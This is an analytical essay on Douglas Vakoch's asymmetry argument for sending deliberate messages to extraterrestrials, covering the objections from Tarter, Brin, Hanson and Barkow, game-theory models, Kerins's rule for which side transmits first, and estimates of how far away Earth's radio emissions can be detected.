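# Vakoch's asymmetry argument for transmitting to extraterrestrials, and the objections to it

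## Why have searchers mostly listened, and what if everyone does the same?

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) tries to find other technological civilizations by detecting their signals or other traces of their technology. Modern SETI began in about 1960. Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison argued in 1959 that radio could carry a detectable signal between the stars, and a year later the astronomer Frank Drake began Project Ozma, the first radio search. No search has detected a confirmed signal, an absence known as the Great Silence.

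Nearly all of this work has been listening. Active SETI, also called METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence), means sending deliberate signals to possible civilizations before anyone has detected them. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, compares listening and transmitting to passive and active sonar, where a submarine crew either listens quietly or sends out a ping and waits for the echo. The psychologist Douglas Vakoch argued in a 2011 paper, "Asymmetry in Active SETI", that Earth should transmit. He started from the reason listeners give for keeping quiet, which is that any civilization we could contact is probably much older than ours.

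A listener might detect a beacon, a powerful, repeated signal built for unknown civilizations to notice. A listener might also detect leakage radiation, the radio emission that escapes from a planet as a by-product of broadcasting, radar and communications. Radio searchers commonly assume that leakage would be too weak to find easily, according to *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (2026), so they look for beacons. But a beacon exists only if somebody has chosen to build and pay for one.

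### What Earth has sent

The first deliberate transmission was sent to Venus in 1962, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026). The first aimed at the stars was sent from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico in 1974. It lasted three minutes, held 1,679 bits and was directed at M13, a star cluster about 24,000 light years away. Its makers meant to demonstrate what radio astronomy could do, and they wrote at the time that it was "very unlikely to produce interstellar discourse in the foreseeable future". In 1983 the astronomers Masaki Morimoto and Hisashi Hirabayashi sent a set of pictures to the star Altair from a dish at Stanford University. The last page has the word "toast" in Japanese and English beside the formula for alcohol, according to Williams (2026) in *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part IV*.

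The most sustained effort to transmit was at Evpatoria in Crimea, where the Russian radio scientist Alexander Zaitsev and his colleagues used a 70-metre planetary radar to send three sets of messages between 1999 and 2003. In October 2017, METI International, a non-profit that Vakoch founded in 2015, sent a scientific and mathematical tutorial toward Luyten's Star from a transmitter at Tromsø, Norway.

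The table gives one target for each of seven messages. The last column shows when a reply would arrive if somebody received the message and answered at once. It is the date of sending plus twice the distance in light-years.

| Message | Sent | Target | Distance (light years) | Earliest reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arecibo message | 1974 | M13 | about 24,000 | about the year 50,000 |
| Message to Altair | 1983 | Altair | 16.7 | 2017 |
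| Cosmic Call 1 (Evpatoria) | 1999 | 16 Cygni A | 70.5 | 2140 |
| Teen Age Message (Evpatoria) | 2001 | 47 Ursae Majoris | 45.9 | 2093 |
| Cosmic Call 2 (Evpatoria) | 2003 | Gliese 49 | 32.8 | 2069 |
| A Message From Earth | 2008 | Gliese 581 | 20.3 | 2049 |
| Sónar Calling (METI International) | 2017 | Luyten's Star | 12.4 | 2042 |

Cortellesi (2020), in *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, counted 16 distinct messages to 26 targets. None amounts to a beacon. Wright considers every transmission so far extremely brief, narrowly aimed and hardly stronger than an ordinary interplanetary radar pulse. He adds that nobody is running a broad programme to watch the targets for replies.

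### The case for listening

Between 1997 and 1999 the SETI Institute, a research organization in California, held workshops to plan the next two decades of searching. The participants considered transmitting and decided against it, at least for those two decades (which have now passed). Jill Tarter, an astronomer at the institute, set out their reasons in *What If Everybody Is Listening And Nobody Is Transmitting?*

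Her argument begins with the likely age of other civilizations. Humans have used radio for about a century, in a galaxy about ten billion years old. We couldn't detect a technology more primitive than ours across interstellar distances, so any civilization we detect must be at least as advanced as we are. It took more than four billion years of planetary and biological evolution to produce radio telescopes on Earth, and it would be a strange coincidence if another planet had reached the same point in the same century. Such a civilization must therefore be older than ours, possibly by billions of years.

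The Harvard physicist Paul Horowitz added that contact with us is unlikely to be the other civilization's first. An old civilization will have made contact many times, he argued, and may already follow a galactic protocol for exchanging information, which a newcomer's transmissions would have no chance of matching.

Transmitting also takes more work than listening. Listening requires a receiver and some luck, and the search could succeed tomorrow. A transmitter has to be running when the recipients happen to look our way with the right instrument, and since nobody knows when that will be, it has to run for a very long time. Tarter estimates that a signal would take 70,000 years to reach the far parts of the galaxy, and a reply would take just as long. Humans are bad at projects of this length. To test this, she searched the web for phrases of the form "hundred year plan" and found that the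 results for periods beyond a century were mostly science fiction and religion. Older civilizations, which have more time and ability, should therefore do the transmitting.

Horowitz's conclusion does not follow from age alone. In a galaxy where contacts happen once in ten million years, even a million-year-old civilization would probably be meeting its first neighbour. Tarter's 70,000 years applies to a beacon for the whole galaxy, whereas an answer from Luyten's Star would take 25 years. The weakest step is from "the older party should transmit" to "the older party does transmit", which has to be true for a listening programme to work. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt it: a high-power beacon that runs long enough for new civilizations to emerge would be very expensive even for its builders, and over such periods they might prefer to send probes, which can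 bring back other kinds of information. Tarter concedes that the searches will fail if no older technologies exist, and writes that humanity may then someday have to transmit for the benefit of those who come later.

### How likely is an older partner?

Suppose that every civilization stays detectable for L years and that we meet one at a random moment in that period. The chance that it is in its first century, as we are, is 100/L. That is 1 in 10,000 if L is one million years, 1 in 100 if L is 10,000 years, and 1 in 2 if L is only 200 years. The argument assumes that the other civilization is probably older than ours, so it depends on long lifetimes, which nobody has observed.

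It also assumes that civilizations arise at a steady rate, that an old one is as easy to detect as a young one, and that all of them last equally long. The last assumption can be dropped. If lifetimes vary but all exceed a century, L is the average lifetime, which a few long-lived civilizations can raise a great deal. For example, if 99 out of 100 civilizations die after 200 years and the hundredth survives for a million, the average lifetime is about 10,200 years, and only about one contact in a hundred would be with a civilization in its first century.

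Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, work this out more formally. They compare the situation to an old forest, where thousand-year-old trees are rare among all the trees that ever sprout but common among those a visitor sees, because they are still standing. In their model lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with mean τ,

Pr(L) = (1/τ) e^(−L/τ),

and the chance of detecting a civilization is proportional to its lifetime. Since τ is unknown, they estimate it from the single available fact, that our own civilization has lasted as long as it has, combined with a prior chosen to carry little information and an upper limit on τ. First contact is then more likely than not to be with an older civilization, provided the upper limit is at least about 2.7 times our own age. Counted from the start of radio, that is some 270 years, which is not much to ask. But "more likely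 than not" is a good deal weaker than 9,999 in 10,000, and the stronger figure still requires average lifetimes of a million years.

The result would reverse if civilizations became so hard to detect as they aged that long-lived ones offered fewer chances of detection over their whole lives than short-lived ones. Kipping and colleagues think this is unlikely because a large technology leaves many kinds of traces, though they acknowledge that Earth's own radio leakage has been falling.

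### The SETI paradox

Older civilizations may still listen far more than they transmit, as we do. In *The SETI Paradox*, Zaitsev compared the time humans had spent on the two activities. About a hundred search programmes added up to several years of listening, while Arecibo and the three Evpatoria projects had transmitted for a total of 37 hours. He put the ratio at less than one percent; 37 hours is about 0.4 percent of even a single year. By comparison, one astronomer has sent more than 85 hours of powerful radar signals for ordinary scientific work, according to *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026).

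Zaitsev expressed the consequence through the Drake equation, which estimates the number N of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying the rate of star formation by a series of fractions and finally by the length of time a civilization transmits. He inserted one more factor, f_m, for the share of technically capable civilizations that actually send messages:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × f_m × L

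If humanity is typical, f_m is close to zero, and so is N, however many civilizations exist. He concluded that "searching is meaningless if no one feels the need to transmit".

Tarter and Horowitz can reply that humanity is not typical. We keep quiet because we are young, so our habits are poor evidence of what older civilizations do. Zaitsev's estimate of f_m, the fraction of civilizations that deliberately transmit, is based on one civilization in its first century of radio, while any civilization we contact would probably be much older. This reply shows that f_m could be high, but it gives no evidence that it is.

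Another objection is that a civilization that never sends a message may still reveal itself through leakage, its accidental radio and radar transmissions. In *Rationale for METI* (Zaitsev, 2011), Zaitsev himself later estimated that others are about a million times more likely to detect our radar signals than our messages. If that is right, a galaxy full of listeners need not be silent, and the paradox holds strictly only for beacons. Cortellesi accordingly restates the paradox to say that at least one civilization must not suppress its detectable signs, of which deliberate messages are merely the most effective. The strength of this objection depends on how far away leakage can be detected, and the UCLA results suggest that the chance of detecting it from elsewhere is small.

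Kerins (2020), in *Mutual detectability*, tries to break the deadlock with a rule for who goes first. Inhabitants of some planets could see Earth pass in front of the Sun, while we could see their planet pass in front of its star. Each side can work out which has the better evidence that the other's world is habitable, and Kerins gives that side the "onus to transmit". For planets about the size of Earth in the habitable zones of stars dimmer than the Sun, which are the large majority, the onus falls on the planet's inhabitants. So Earth may listen to those systems without contributing to the paradox. The rule needs no assumption about age, but it works only if both sides choose the same measure of evidence. Kerins also grants that the side with the onus might keep silent out of fear.

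### Transmission as a prisoner's dilemma

De Vladar (2012), in *The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence*, explains the silence with game theory. Two civilizations each choose either to listen only or to listen and transmit. Transmitting costs c, and detecting the other side's signal is worth 1 + c. The reward when both transmit is ρ. If the recipient is belligerent, a civilization that transmits without hearing anything also pays a large cost e for exploitation. Our payoffs are these:

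| | They only listen | They also transmit |
|---|---|---|
| We only listen | 0 | 1 + c |
| We also transmit | −c, or −c − e if they are belligerent | ρ |

In the friendly case with ρ equal to 1, two-way contact brings nothing beyond detection. If the others are silent, we get 0 by listening and −c by transmitting. If they transmit, we get 1 + c by listening and 1 by also transmitting. Listening is better by c either way. The others face the same choice, so both sides listen and get 0, although each would get 1 if both transmitted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the cost of transmitting is enough to create it even when neither side is hostile.

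A conversation might be worth much more than detection alone, so De Vladar lets ρ rise. He writes that mutual transmission becomes a second stable outcome once ρ exceeds 1, but his own payoffs require ρ > 1 + c. Below that level, either side does better by switching off its transmitter and listening for free.

In practice we know neither what the others are like nor what they are doing. Let r be the proportion of civilizations that are friendly and q the probability that a civilization transmits. Transmitting then pays, on average, when

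q > [e(1 − r) + c] / [e(1 − r) + ρ − 1].

De Vladar illustrates this with c = 1, ρ = 200 and e = 1,000. If every civilization is friendly, transmitting is worthwhile once about 0.5 percent of the others transmit. If one in ten is belligerent, the threshold rises to 34 percent, and if half are, it rises to 72 percent. If nobody else transmits, q is zero and transmitting is a net loss however large the reward, even if every civilization is friendly.

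De Vladar still favours active SETI. He treats every value of q and r as equally likely, and looks for the frequency of transmission at which we would fare equally well whether or not transmitting was the right choice. As long as ρ is below about e/6, that frequency is roughly 2(c + 1)/e. His guesses of up to a billion euros for the programme and ten trillion for the damage put it between one star in 100,000 and one in 10,000, or 10 to 100 of the million stars in a sensitive survey. This is a hedge rather than the policy with the highest expected payoff, and it has the odd result that the greater the reward from contact, the less often we should transmit. Treating all values of q as equally likely is also generous, since it gives even odds that most civilizations transmit. The Great Silence counts only somewhat against that, because radio searches have covered just a modest share of the few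 hundred thousand relevant nearby stars, according to *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026).

Two simplifications in de Vladar's model matter more than its numbers. First, each game is played once, so a signal from Earth can never prompt a reply, which is the main purpose of sending one. De Vladar raises the possibility that we could trigger an exchange, but leaves it to a model with repeated moves. Second, he gives both sides the same costs and rewards, and acknowledges that this omits the strong asymmetry between a very young civilization and its probably older partners. For Horowitz and Tarter, that asymmetry settles who should transmit first. Vakoch (2007), in *Metalaw as a Foundation for Active SETI*, identified it as the presupposition behind listening, but he proposes that humanity, the younger party, should transmit.

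## Why does Vakoch conclude that the younger civilization should transmit?

Horowitz and Tarter leave transmitting to the older civilization because it has more time and ability. Vakoch accepts the difference in age but asks which civilization should transmit first to give the two the best chance of understanding each other.

The idea of transmitting after an unsuccessful search is older than Vakoch's work. In *Advantages of Active SETI*, Vakoch (2005) quotes the report of Project Cyclops, a NASA design study from the early 1970s. The report suggested that if the nearest 1,000 stars proved silent, we might send beacons to them for a year or more before searching farther out. By 2005, Project Phoenix had searched nearly 1,000 nearby stars.

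Vakoch gave his fullest account in the 2011 paper. He made the same arguments more briefly in *The Importance of Active SETI*, an essay that the online magazine Cato Unbound published in 2014. Together with his conference papers of 2005 and 2007, the essay yields five premises:

1. An experienced civilization would decode our message better than we would decode one of theirs.
2. The younger party has more to gain from contact, so it should be willing to invest more.
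3. Older civilizations may reply only to those who address them first.
4. A young, precarious civilization has rare information to offer, including a data point for a "galactic census" of how long civilizations last.
5. The longer we delay, the later any reply will come.

The points about comprehension, need and delay come from the 2014 essay, and the offer of rare information comes from the two conference papers. The idea that others may be waiting for us to transmit appears in all three texts. Vakoch concludes that we should transmit as well as listen.

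Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, reads the 2011 paper differently. In his summary, advanced civilizations may use radio less than we do, so they neither leak radio signals nor send any toward us, and the younger civilization has to transmit. In the 2014 essay, by contrast, Vakoch expects older civilizations to have excellent radio telescopes. Both arguments could be right, but a problem with Haqq-Misra's version is that a civilization that has stopped transmitting by radio may also have stopped listening for it.

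### Who would understand whom?

A civilization that has made contact before may have learned what newcomers tend to know, such as prime numbers or the periodic table, and can build its messages on that. Vakoch doubts that this would be enough. The senders would have to guess that we rely heavily on vision, and they might overestimate our mathematics and science. He argues that if they are better than we are at writing messages, they should also be better at reading them. We might therefore understand each other sooner if we first told them how we see the world.

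It makes sense for the younger civilization to transmit first because anyone composing a first message to strangers has to guess what they are like, whereas a civilization that reads our message has some evidence about us. Skill alone is not a reason for this order, since experience should make the older civilization better at both composing and interpreting messages.

We must still decode the reply, however, so what we gain is a reply framed in our terms. Let a be the chance that they decode our message, b the chance that we decode a reply written for us, and g the chance that we decode a message written for anybody. Writing first gives the better chance of comprehension when

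a × b > g.

If extraterrestrials would decode our message 90 percent of the time and we would understand a general message from them 30 percent of the time, a reply tailored to us has to succeed more than a third of the time to do better than the general message. If we would understand the general message 80 percent of the time, the tailored reply has to succeed more than about 89 percent of the time, which leaves little to gain.

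Horowitz objected that our transmissions would have no chance of matching an established galactic protocol. Vakoch could answer that experienced civilizations must have met other newcomers who did not know it. The astronomer Seth Shostak, Vakoch's colleague at the SETI Institute, would help the recipients by sending them the entire internet. *Is it time to take the search for intelligent aliens to the next level?* reports that he compared this to giving people in the 19th century a large stock of hieroglyphics, which they could work out from the redundancy. But Vakoch, like Horowitz, infers experience from age, and an old civilization in a sparsely populated galaxy may never have read a message from anyone else.

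### A partner 50 light years away

Suppose an older civilization 50 light years away runs a beacon, and we detect it today but cannot decode it. If we answer in our own terms, our message takes 50 years to arrive and their tailored reply takes another 50 to come back, 100 years in all. If we have detected nothing and transmit blind to the same star, a reply also takes 100 years. Transmitting first saves no time over answering a signal we have already detected.

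Transmitting today saves time if we would otherwise find the beacon late. If we would not detect it for another 40 years, for example, transmitting today brings the tailored reply after 100 years instead of 140. If the other civilization sends nothing until somebody addresses it, listening alone would never bring a reply.

If we detected a beacon, we would also know where to aim. Gertz (2016) writes in *Reviewing METI* that radio waves that left Earth in 1930 had by then traveled 86 light years and passed about 7,000 stars. At the same density, roughly 1,400 stars lie within 50 light years. Without a beacon, we would have to choose among them or transmit to them all.

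### Brin's beacons and pings

The science fiction writer David Brin, who helped draft two protocols on contact for the SETI community, answered Vakoch in *Trust Me, I Know Exactly What's Out There!*, also published by Cato Unbound. He called Vakoch's essay possibly the first cogent argument for Active SETI, but rejected it.

Brin took the point to be that writing first saves the travel time of one message. If the older civilization writes first, its message travels to us, ours travels to them and their tailored reply comes back, which takes 150 years at a distance of 50 light years. If we write first, the exchange takes 100 years. But we don't have to wait the extra 50 years if their message is already arriving.

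Brin argues that beacons carrying tutorials would save far more time, since each new civilization could start learning as soon as it built a receiver. They would also be far less of a burden for an advanced civilization than our transmissions are for us. No search has found one, and Brin regards this as the one null result in SETI that is "already definitive".

Older civilizations could do even less, sending only an occasional ping to every nearby planet whose atmosphere is out of chemical equilibrium, a possible sign of life. They would invite the inhabitants to answer when ready and promise to handle the decoding. This is a serious problem for Vakoch's argument from comprehension. If the older civilization can send the first signal and still do all the difficult decoding, its skill at decoding is no reason for us to go first. Brin concludes that if advanced civilizations are silent, the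 leading explanations are that they are absent or that they "know something we don't know".

Vakoch did not reply in the exchange, but he could question how much silence there has been. A ten-year search with the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia found no signals. The searchers concluded from this, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one star in 16,000 within 20,000 light years has a transmitter their search could detect, as Universe Today reported in *We've Been Listening for Ten Years. Here's What We Heard*. That still allows up to 62,500 such transmitters for every billion stars.

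Pings are much harder to rule out than beacons. The SETI Institute's searches observed each star for only ten minutes, according to Gertz. If a civilization pinged us for one hour a year, one such observation would have about a 1 in 7,500 chance of catching any of it. *Interstellar Beacons* (Centauri Dreams, 2009) argued that the best way to find powerful but intermittent signals is to watch continuously. So Brin's null result is good evidence against bright nearby beacons that are always on, but not against the pings he proposes.

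This answer does little to help Vakoch's argument. If we may have missed a signal, the obvious remedy is to listen better, which Gertz argues we should do because the searches are incomplete. Vakoch needs a reason to think that older civilizations are present but would not transmit first.

### Why would they wait, and why would they answer?

Vakoch suggested in 2005 that other civilizations may have a policy of not making themselves known "unless explicitly asked". We might have to apply to join the "Galactic Club", a supposed community of civilizations already in contact, instead of waiting for an invitation. He gives the same reason in a 2024 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Douglas Vakoch on The Promise and Perils of Contacting Extraterrestrials*. He would gladly leave the burden of transmitting to the older civilization if it were willing, but it may want to see that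 we have "skin in the game". Unlike radio leakage, a deliberate signal would show that we want contact.

This adds a third explanation to Brin's two. Even Gertz, who opposes transmitting, calls a version of it "perfectly plausible", but nobody has any evidence for it. It also has to hold for every older civilization within range, because listening could succeed if even one of them transmitted. Vakoch can accept this, since he wants to transmit in case none of them do, while still listening for any that do.

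Older civilizations may also stay silent because they have little to gain. Vakoch argues that younger civilizations benefit more from contact and might be expected to put more effort into it. When he surveyed people around the world about what they would say to another civilization, one of the strongest messages was "Please help". He thinks a civilization that has lasted thousands or millions of years could teach us something about stability.

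Which civilization should transmit depends on how much effort it would take each one, as well as on how much each needs contact. Suppose contact is worth 100 times as much to us as to an older civilization, but a beacon would take up 1,000 times as large a share of our resources as of theirs. They would then get ten times as much benefit for their effort as we would. Our greater need gives us a reason to transmit only if they are not going to.

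If older civilizations gain so little from contact that they never transmit, they may not bother to reply either. Vakoch's claim that we have something to offer could give them a reason to. In his 2007 paper he drew on metalaw, a set of principles for relations between civilizations that the lawyers Andrew Haley and Ernst Fasan developed. One of Fasan's ethical principles is that one race should help another by its own activities. Vakoch asked how a young civilization could help an older one, and suggested that its "very precarious and vulnerable nature" may be a rare commodity. He observed that few people had proposed that humanity should contribute to the Galactic Club as well as enjoy its benefits.

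The asymmetry supports the claim of rarity, because if civilizations last a million years on average, they would seldom meet one as young as ours. The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the Cato Unbound exchange, thinks we are very unlikely to have much general information that very old civilizations could use. He allows that they might be interested in information specific to our circumstances. A first-hand account of being a young civilization would be information of that kind, but they might not value it, since they may have records of their own youth.

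With the "galactic census", Vakoch tries to find a benefit of transmitting that does not depend on our survival. Even if humanity died out before a reply came, others would learn something from its transmissions about how long civilizations willing to transmit tend to last. But a single message would show only that we existed on a certain date. A long series would show more, but Vakoch expects gaps when interest or funding runs out, and the recipients could not distinguish an extinct civilization from one that had cancelled the programme.

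Gertz worries that information might be the only thing civilizations in the galaxy can trade, and that if we gave all of ours away, nobody would have a reason to answer. He would send samples, such as some Beethoven and Maxwell's equations "but not yet Einstein", and let the recipients barter for the rest. This conflicts with Shostak's advice to send everything, which would make the message easier to decode but leave us with less to trade.

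### Project Ozma and what a null result would show

Vakoch gives two reasons for starting now. The first is that future generations will have to wait longer for a reply if we delay. This is true, but a delay can also improve the attempt. Haqq-Misra expects transmitting to become cheaper as space telescopes characterize nearby planets and provide a better list of targets. If we waited ten years to transmit to a star 50 light years away, the earliest reply would arrive in 110 years instead of 100. The wait might be worthwhile if it reduced the number of candidate stars from 1,400 to a few dozen.

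His other reason is that any starting date is somewhat arbitrary, as it was for Project Ozma. In 1960 Drake observed two nearby stars for about 140 hours, one frequency at a time. The search looks absurdly limited in hindsight, but it tested a possibility that only an experiment could rule out, that almost every star had inhabitants transmitting at the chosen frequency. Vakoch wants to test a similarly narrow hypothesis, that civilizations are plentiful and will respond to a deliberate signal from us.

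In *Integrating Active and Passive SETI Programs* (2010), Vakoch proposed a timetable for such tests. Each message would tell its recipients when we hoped to receive a first reply. The dates for different stars would fall in different years but on the same day of the year, perhaps the summer solstice, and astronomers would gather annually for a "first reception day".

What would we learn if the day passed in silence? Perhaps the star has no inhabitants. They might also have been looking elsewhere when the message arrived, failed to understand it or decided not to answer. Let f be the proportion of stars with a civilization willing to reply, and d the chance that such a civilization notices and understands our message. If n stars stay silent and we would have detected a reply from any of them, the 95 percent upper limit is roughly

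f × d < 3/n.

If all 1,400 stars within 50 light years stayed silent, f × d would be below about 0.2 percent. If d is 1, fewer than one star in about 470 would have a willing respondent. If d is 1 in 100, f could still be as high as 21 percent, or about one star in five.

For messages like those sent so far, d may be very small. Centauri Dreams judged that these transmissions are probably too short to detect, and that recipients could not confirm them with a second observation because they were not repeated. An informative test would need long, repeated transmissions and observers on Earth who were still watching a century later, whereas Drake had his result after 140 hours.

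### Kerins's rival rule

Horowitz, Tarter and Vakoch all decide which civilization should signal first by comparing the civilizations' ages. Kerins instead compares the evidence each has about the other's planet, and he derives his rule from four laws. Contact is more likely when each side has evidence of the other (mutuality), and when both have the same type of evidence, so that each can judge how good the other's is (symmetry). Both should rely on simple evidence that the less advanced side can also recognize (opportunity). The side with the better evidence of this kind should transmit (superiority).

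Where each side can see the other's planet cross its star, he measures the evidence by the total starlight that the planet blocks over time. Compared with Earth's, the strength of this signal is

S/S⊕ = (L/L☉) × (R/R☉)⁻² × (Rp/R⊕)² × (P/1 year)⁻¹ × (t/12.9 hours),

where L and R are the star's luminosity and radius, Rp is the planet's radius, P is the length of its year and t is the duration of each passage. The symbols ☉ and ⊕ stand for the Sun and Earth. Distance drops out because it is the same in both directions. If the ratio is below 1, they have better evidence about us than we have about them, and they should transmit. For planets with about Earth's temperature, this happens when

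Rp/R⊕ ≲ (L/L☉)^(−1/7).

Around a star with 8 percent of the Sun's luminosity, the responsibility falls on the inhabitants of any such planet up to about 1.5 times Earth's radius.

An older civilization may know much more about Earth than this measure captures. Kerins leaves that knowledge out on purpose, because the younger side could not take it into account. He also argues that the side with better evidence has more incentive to transmit, but this is doubtful when the difference in evidence is small. The ratio compares the strength of two signals, not the chances that the planets are inhabited, and a civilization with good telescopes might see both signals clearly. The rule is more convincing as a tie-breaker. In game theory, a Schelling point is a choice that two parties who cannot communicate can each expect the other to make.

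Under Kerins's rule, unlike Vakoch's argument, who should transmit depends on the star. Kerins expects astronomers to find perhaps a thousand or more systems whose inhabitants should transmit to us. Among 74 known planets with roughly Earth's temperature, he found only one, K2-155 d, from which observers could see Earth cross the Sun. Its signal is 3.3 times as strong as Earth's, so by his rule we should transmit to it. It is about 200 light years away, so a reply would take about 400 years.

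## Could transmitting bring harm if Earth can already be detected?

Vakoch wants to reach an older civilization because it would be good at decoding our message. But its age would also make it more dangerous if it were hostile. In *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*, which opened the Cato Unbound exchange, Brin points to the many extinctions and disastrous first contacts in Earth's history. In *Shouting at the Cosmos*, Brin (2006) cites the geographer Jared Diamond on such encounters. Contact between peoples has often led to slavery and colonial rule, and contact between species from separate ecosystems has led to extinction.

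The physicist Stephen Hawking made a similar comparison in a 2010 television documentary, citing the fate of the indigenous peoples of the Caribbean after Columbus landed (Billingham and Benford, 2011, *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*). When Mounk raised the history of human imperialism in their 2024 interview, Vakoch answered that those peoples had not invited Columbus, who came for resources and not because of anything they did or didn't do. This reply is fair if extraterrestrial explorers are coming anyway, but weaker if they are choosing between destinations and would prefer one they know to be inhabited.

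Brin, in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, finds Hawking's scenario of plunderers far-fetched, and writes that none of the main opponents of transmitting has argued that an invasion is likely. He considers attacks that would take fewer resources: a civilization could aim an antimatter rocket at Earth at a tenth of the speed of light, or a probe already in the solar system could steer asteroids toward us. A 1,000-tonne craft at that speed would carry about 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules, or roughly 100,000 megatons of TNT. Brin thinks such attacks improbable and raises them only to show that physics allows them.

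### Would an old civilization be kind?

Soviet researchers assumed that any advanced civilization would be both altruistic and socialist. Brin complains that their successors still assume altruism, though no longer socialism. The astronomer Carl Sagan defended the assumption of altruism by arguing that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves, so the ones that survive must be peaceful. Brin answers that rabbits are unaggressive but still spread wherever they can. A species might also have learned to live in peace with its own members but not with anyone else.

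Hanson doubts that aggression is a single trait that fades with progress. As societies advance, he argues, they pick fewer pointless fights but become quicker to exploit those who can't fight back. He compares this to academics who are cordial to their equals but unfairly referee papers by rivals who can't retaliate. Very advanced aliens would consider in detail how humans could eventually help or hurt them. If the asymmetry is as large as Vakoch supposes, we could do little of either today, so their reason for attacking would be what we might later be able to do.

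Hanson adds that we would lose any fight, and that one enemy would be enough to destroy us. The danger therefore depends on both how many civilizations a signal reaches and how many of them are friendly. If one in 100 civilizations were hostile and able to act, a signal that reached 100 would have a 63 percent chance of reaching at least one enemy.

The anthropologist Jerome Barkow, who also took part in the exchange, described how hostility might evolve. Human intelligence may have grown partly through conflict between bands of the same species. A species that became intelligent through conflict with a rival species might automatically hate all other intelligent beings, and its version of SETI could be a search for enemies. Barkow suggested that if we must transmit, we should hide what we look like and send abstract art.

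Hanson objected that a million-year-old civilization would have adapted to conditions much later than those in which it evolved. Barkow replied that selection, not time, changes a species, and that sharks have been around for 450 million years. Ancient xenophobes, he added, "may simply have learned to be very efficient at extermination". Neither has evidence about actual extraterrestrials. Barkow was surprised that people held such strong opinions, and he thought humanity faced likelier dangers.

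*The Search for Technosignatures* describes a bleaker possibility, the "Dark Forest", named after a novel by Liu Cixin. If annihilation outweighs anything a civilization could gain from contact, its best strategy is to stay silent and attack the source of any signal it detects. This assumes the attack would succeed without exposing the attacker to a stronger civilization. Brin also points out that Earth's oxygen has been a detectable sign of life for more than a billion years, so it is very unlikely that anyone nearby destroys every planet with life. Mounk suggests that attackers might instead wait until a species develops radio. We have had radio for only about a century, so our survival so far is little evidence against that.

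### The barn door argument

Vakoch's main answer is that transmitting adds no danger, because any civilization able to reach Earth must already know we are here. Critics call this the barn door argument, since the horses have supposedly left the barn. Vakoch relies on Shostak's extrapolation that if radio telescopes keep improving as they have since the 1930s, within three centuries we could detect television leakage like ours from 500 light years away. An older civilization should have passed that point long ago.

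Vakoch also defended transmitting in *Nature Physics* in 2016, after the physicist Mark Buchanan warned in the same journal that it might be dangerous. In the interview with Mounk, he said, "We've already blown our cover." He conceded that a message could reveal us for the first time to a civilization at our own level, but said that one a couple of hundred years more advanced could already detect us.

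Earth's broadcasts have not yet reached most of the stars in Shostak's range, so it is too strong to say that they can "already" be detected there. Broadcasts from the 1930s have travelled less than 100 light years. At the density of stars near the Sun, they have passed about 10,000 of the roughly 1.4 million stars within 500 light years. But this does not support the critics' case, because a message sent today can never overtake the earlier broadcasts, and anyone with a good enough receiver would detect the television signals first.

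Shostak once wrote that an antenna the size of Chicago could detect us from a few hundred light years away. Billingham and Benford estimated that such an antenna would cost 60 trillion dollars, close to the world's annual output, but they used the area of the whole metropolitan region, 24,800 square kilometres. The city itself covers about 600 square kilometres, and an antenna of that size would cost about 1.5 trillion dollars at their price per square kilometre.

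Even that is more than their own calculation requires. They find that detecting our leakage from 50 light years away takes about one square kilometre of antenna. The area grows with the square of the distance, so 500 light years would take 100 square kilometres, costing about 240 billion dollars. Launching the 1,000-tonne projectile would take around three-quarters of the energy humanity uses in a year, even with a perfectly efficient engine. Anyone who could launch it could probably build the antenna too.

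The barn door argument is therefore right that a dangerous civilization could already detect Earth, but that does not mean every such civilization has built the necessary antenna and pointed it at us. Barkow's xenophobes would have a strong motive to keep watch, and they would probably learn little from a message. The argument is much less reassuring about beings who seldom look for others but would harm us if we caught their attention.

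### From how far away is Earth detectable?

Billingham and Benford conclude that no one with receivers like ours has learned of us from our radio leakage or our deliberate messages. At the distance of Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, our television signals would be about 70 times too weak for the Parkes radio telescope in Australia to detect.

Other signals travel much better. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2013), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, express the distance r at which a given receiver can detect a transmitter as

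r ∝ √(PG / Bν),

where P is the transmitter's power, G is how strongly its antenna concentrates the signal in one direction, B is the bandwidth and ν is the frequency. Planetary radar, which astronomers use to study asteroids and planets, combines high power with a tight beam and a very narrow band. Mobile phones spread their power over a wide band and in all directions.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues assume a receiver of one square kilometre. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) ask in *Earth Detecting Earth* what our own current or planned instruments could detect. For radio, they assume an array of 197 dishes observing for one hour. The table gives the detection distances in light years.

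| Signal | Array of 197 dishes (Sheikh and colleagues) | One-square-kilometre receiver (Haqq-Misra and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Arecibo planetary radar, narrow band | 12,000 | 200,000 |
| PAVE PAWS military radar | – | 60,000 |
| Evpatoria transmitter, narrow band | – | 20,000 |
| NASA's Deep Space Network | 65 | – |
| Television carrier wave | – | 50 |
| Mobile phones | 4 | 0.03 (with broadband television) |
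| Lone Signal message | – | 1.5 |
| Voyager spacecraft transmitter | 0.97 | – |

Sheikh and colleagues find that optical instruments could detect a communications laser from about 5.9 light years away, nitrogen dioxide pollution from 5.7 and city lights from only 0.036.

Two of their radio figures look wrong. The distance for mobile phones should be about 0.8 light years by their own formula and inputs, not 4. They also appear to understate the effective power of the beam from the Deep Space Network, which NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft, by a factor of several hundred. The same method yields more than 2,000 light years with the antenna gain that Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025) give in *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*. Fan and colleagues calculate only about 23 light years because they assume a weaker transmitter, a single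 existing telescope and a signal spread over a much wider band.

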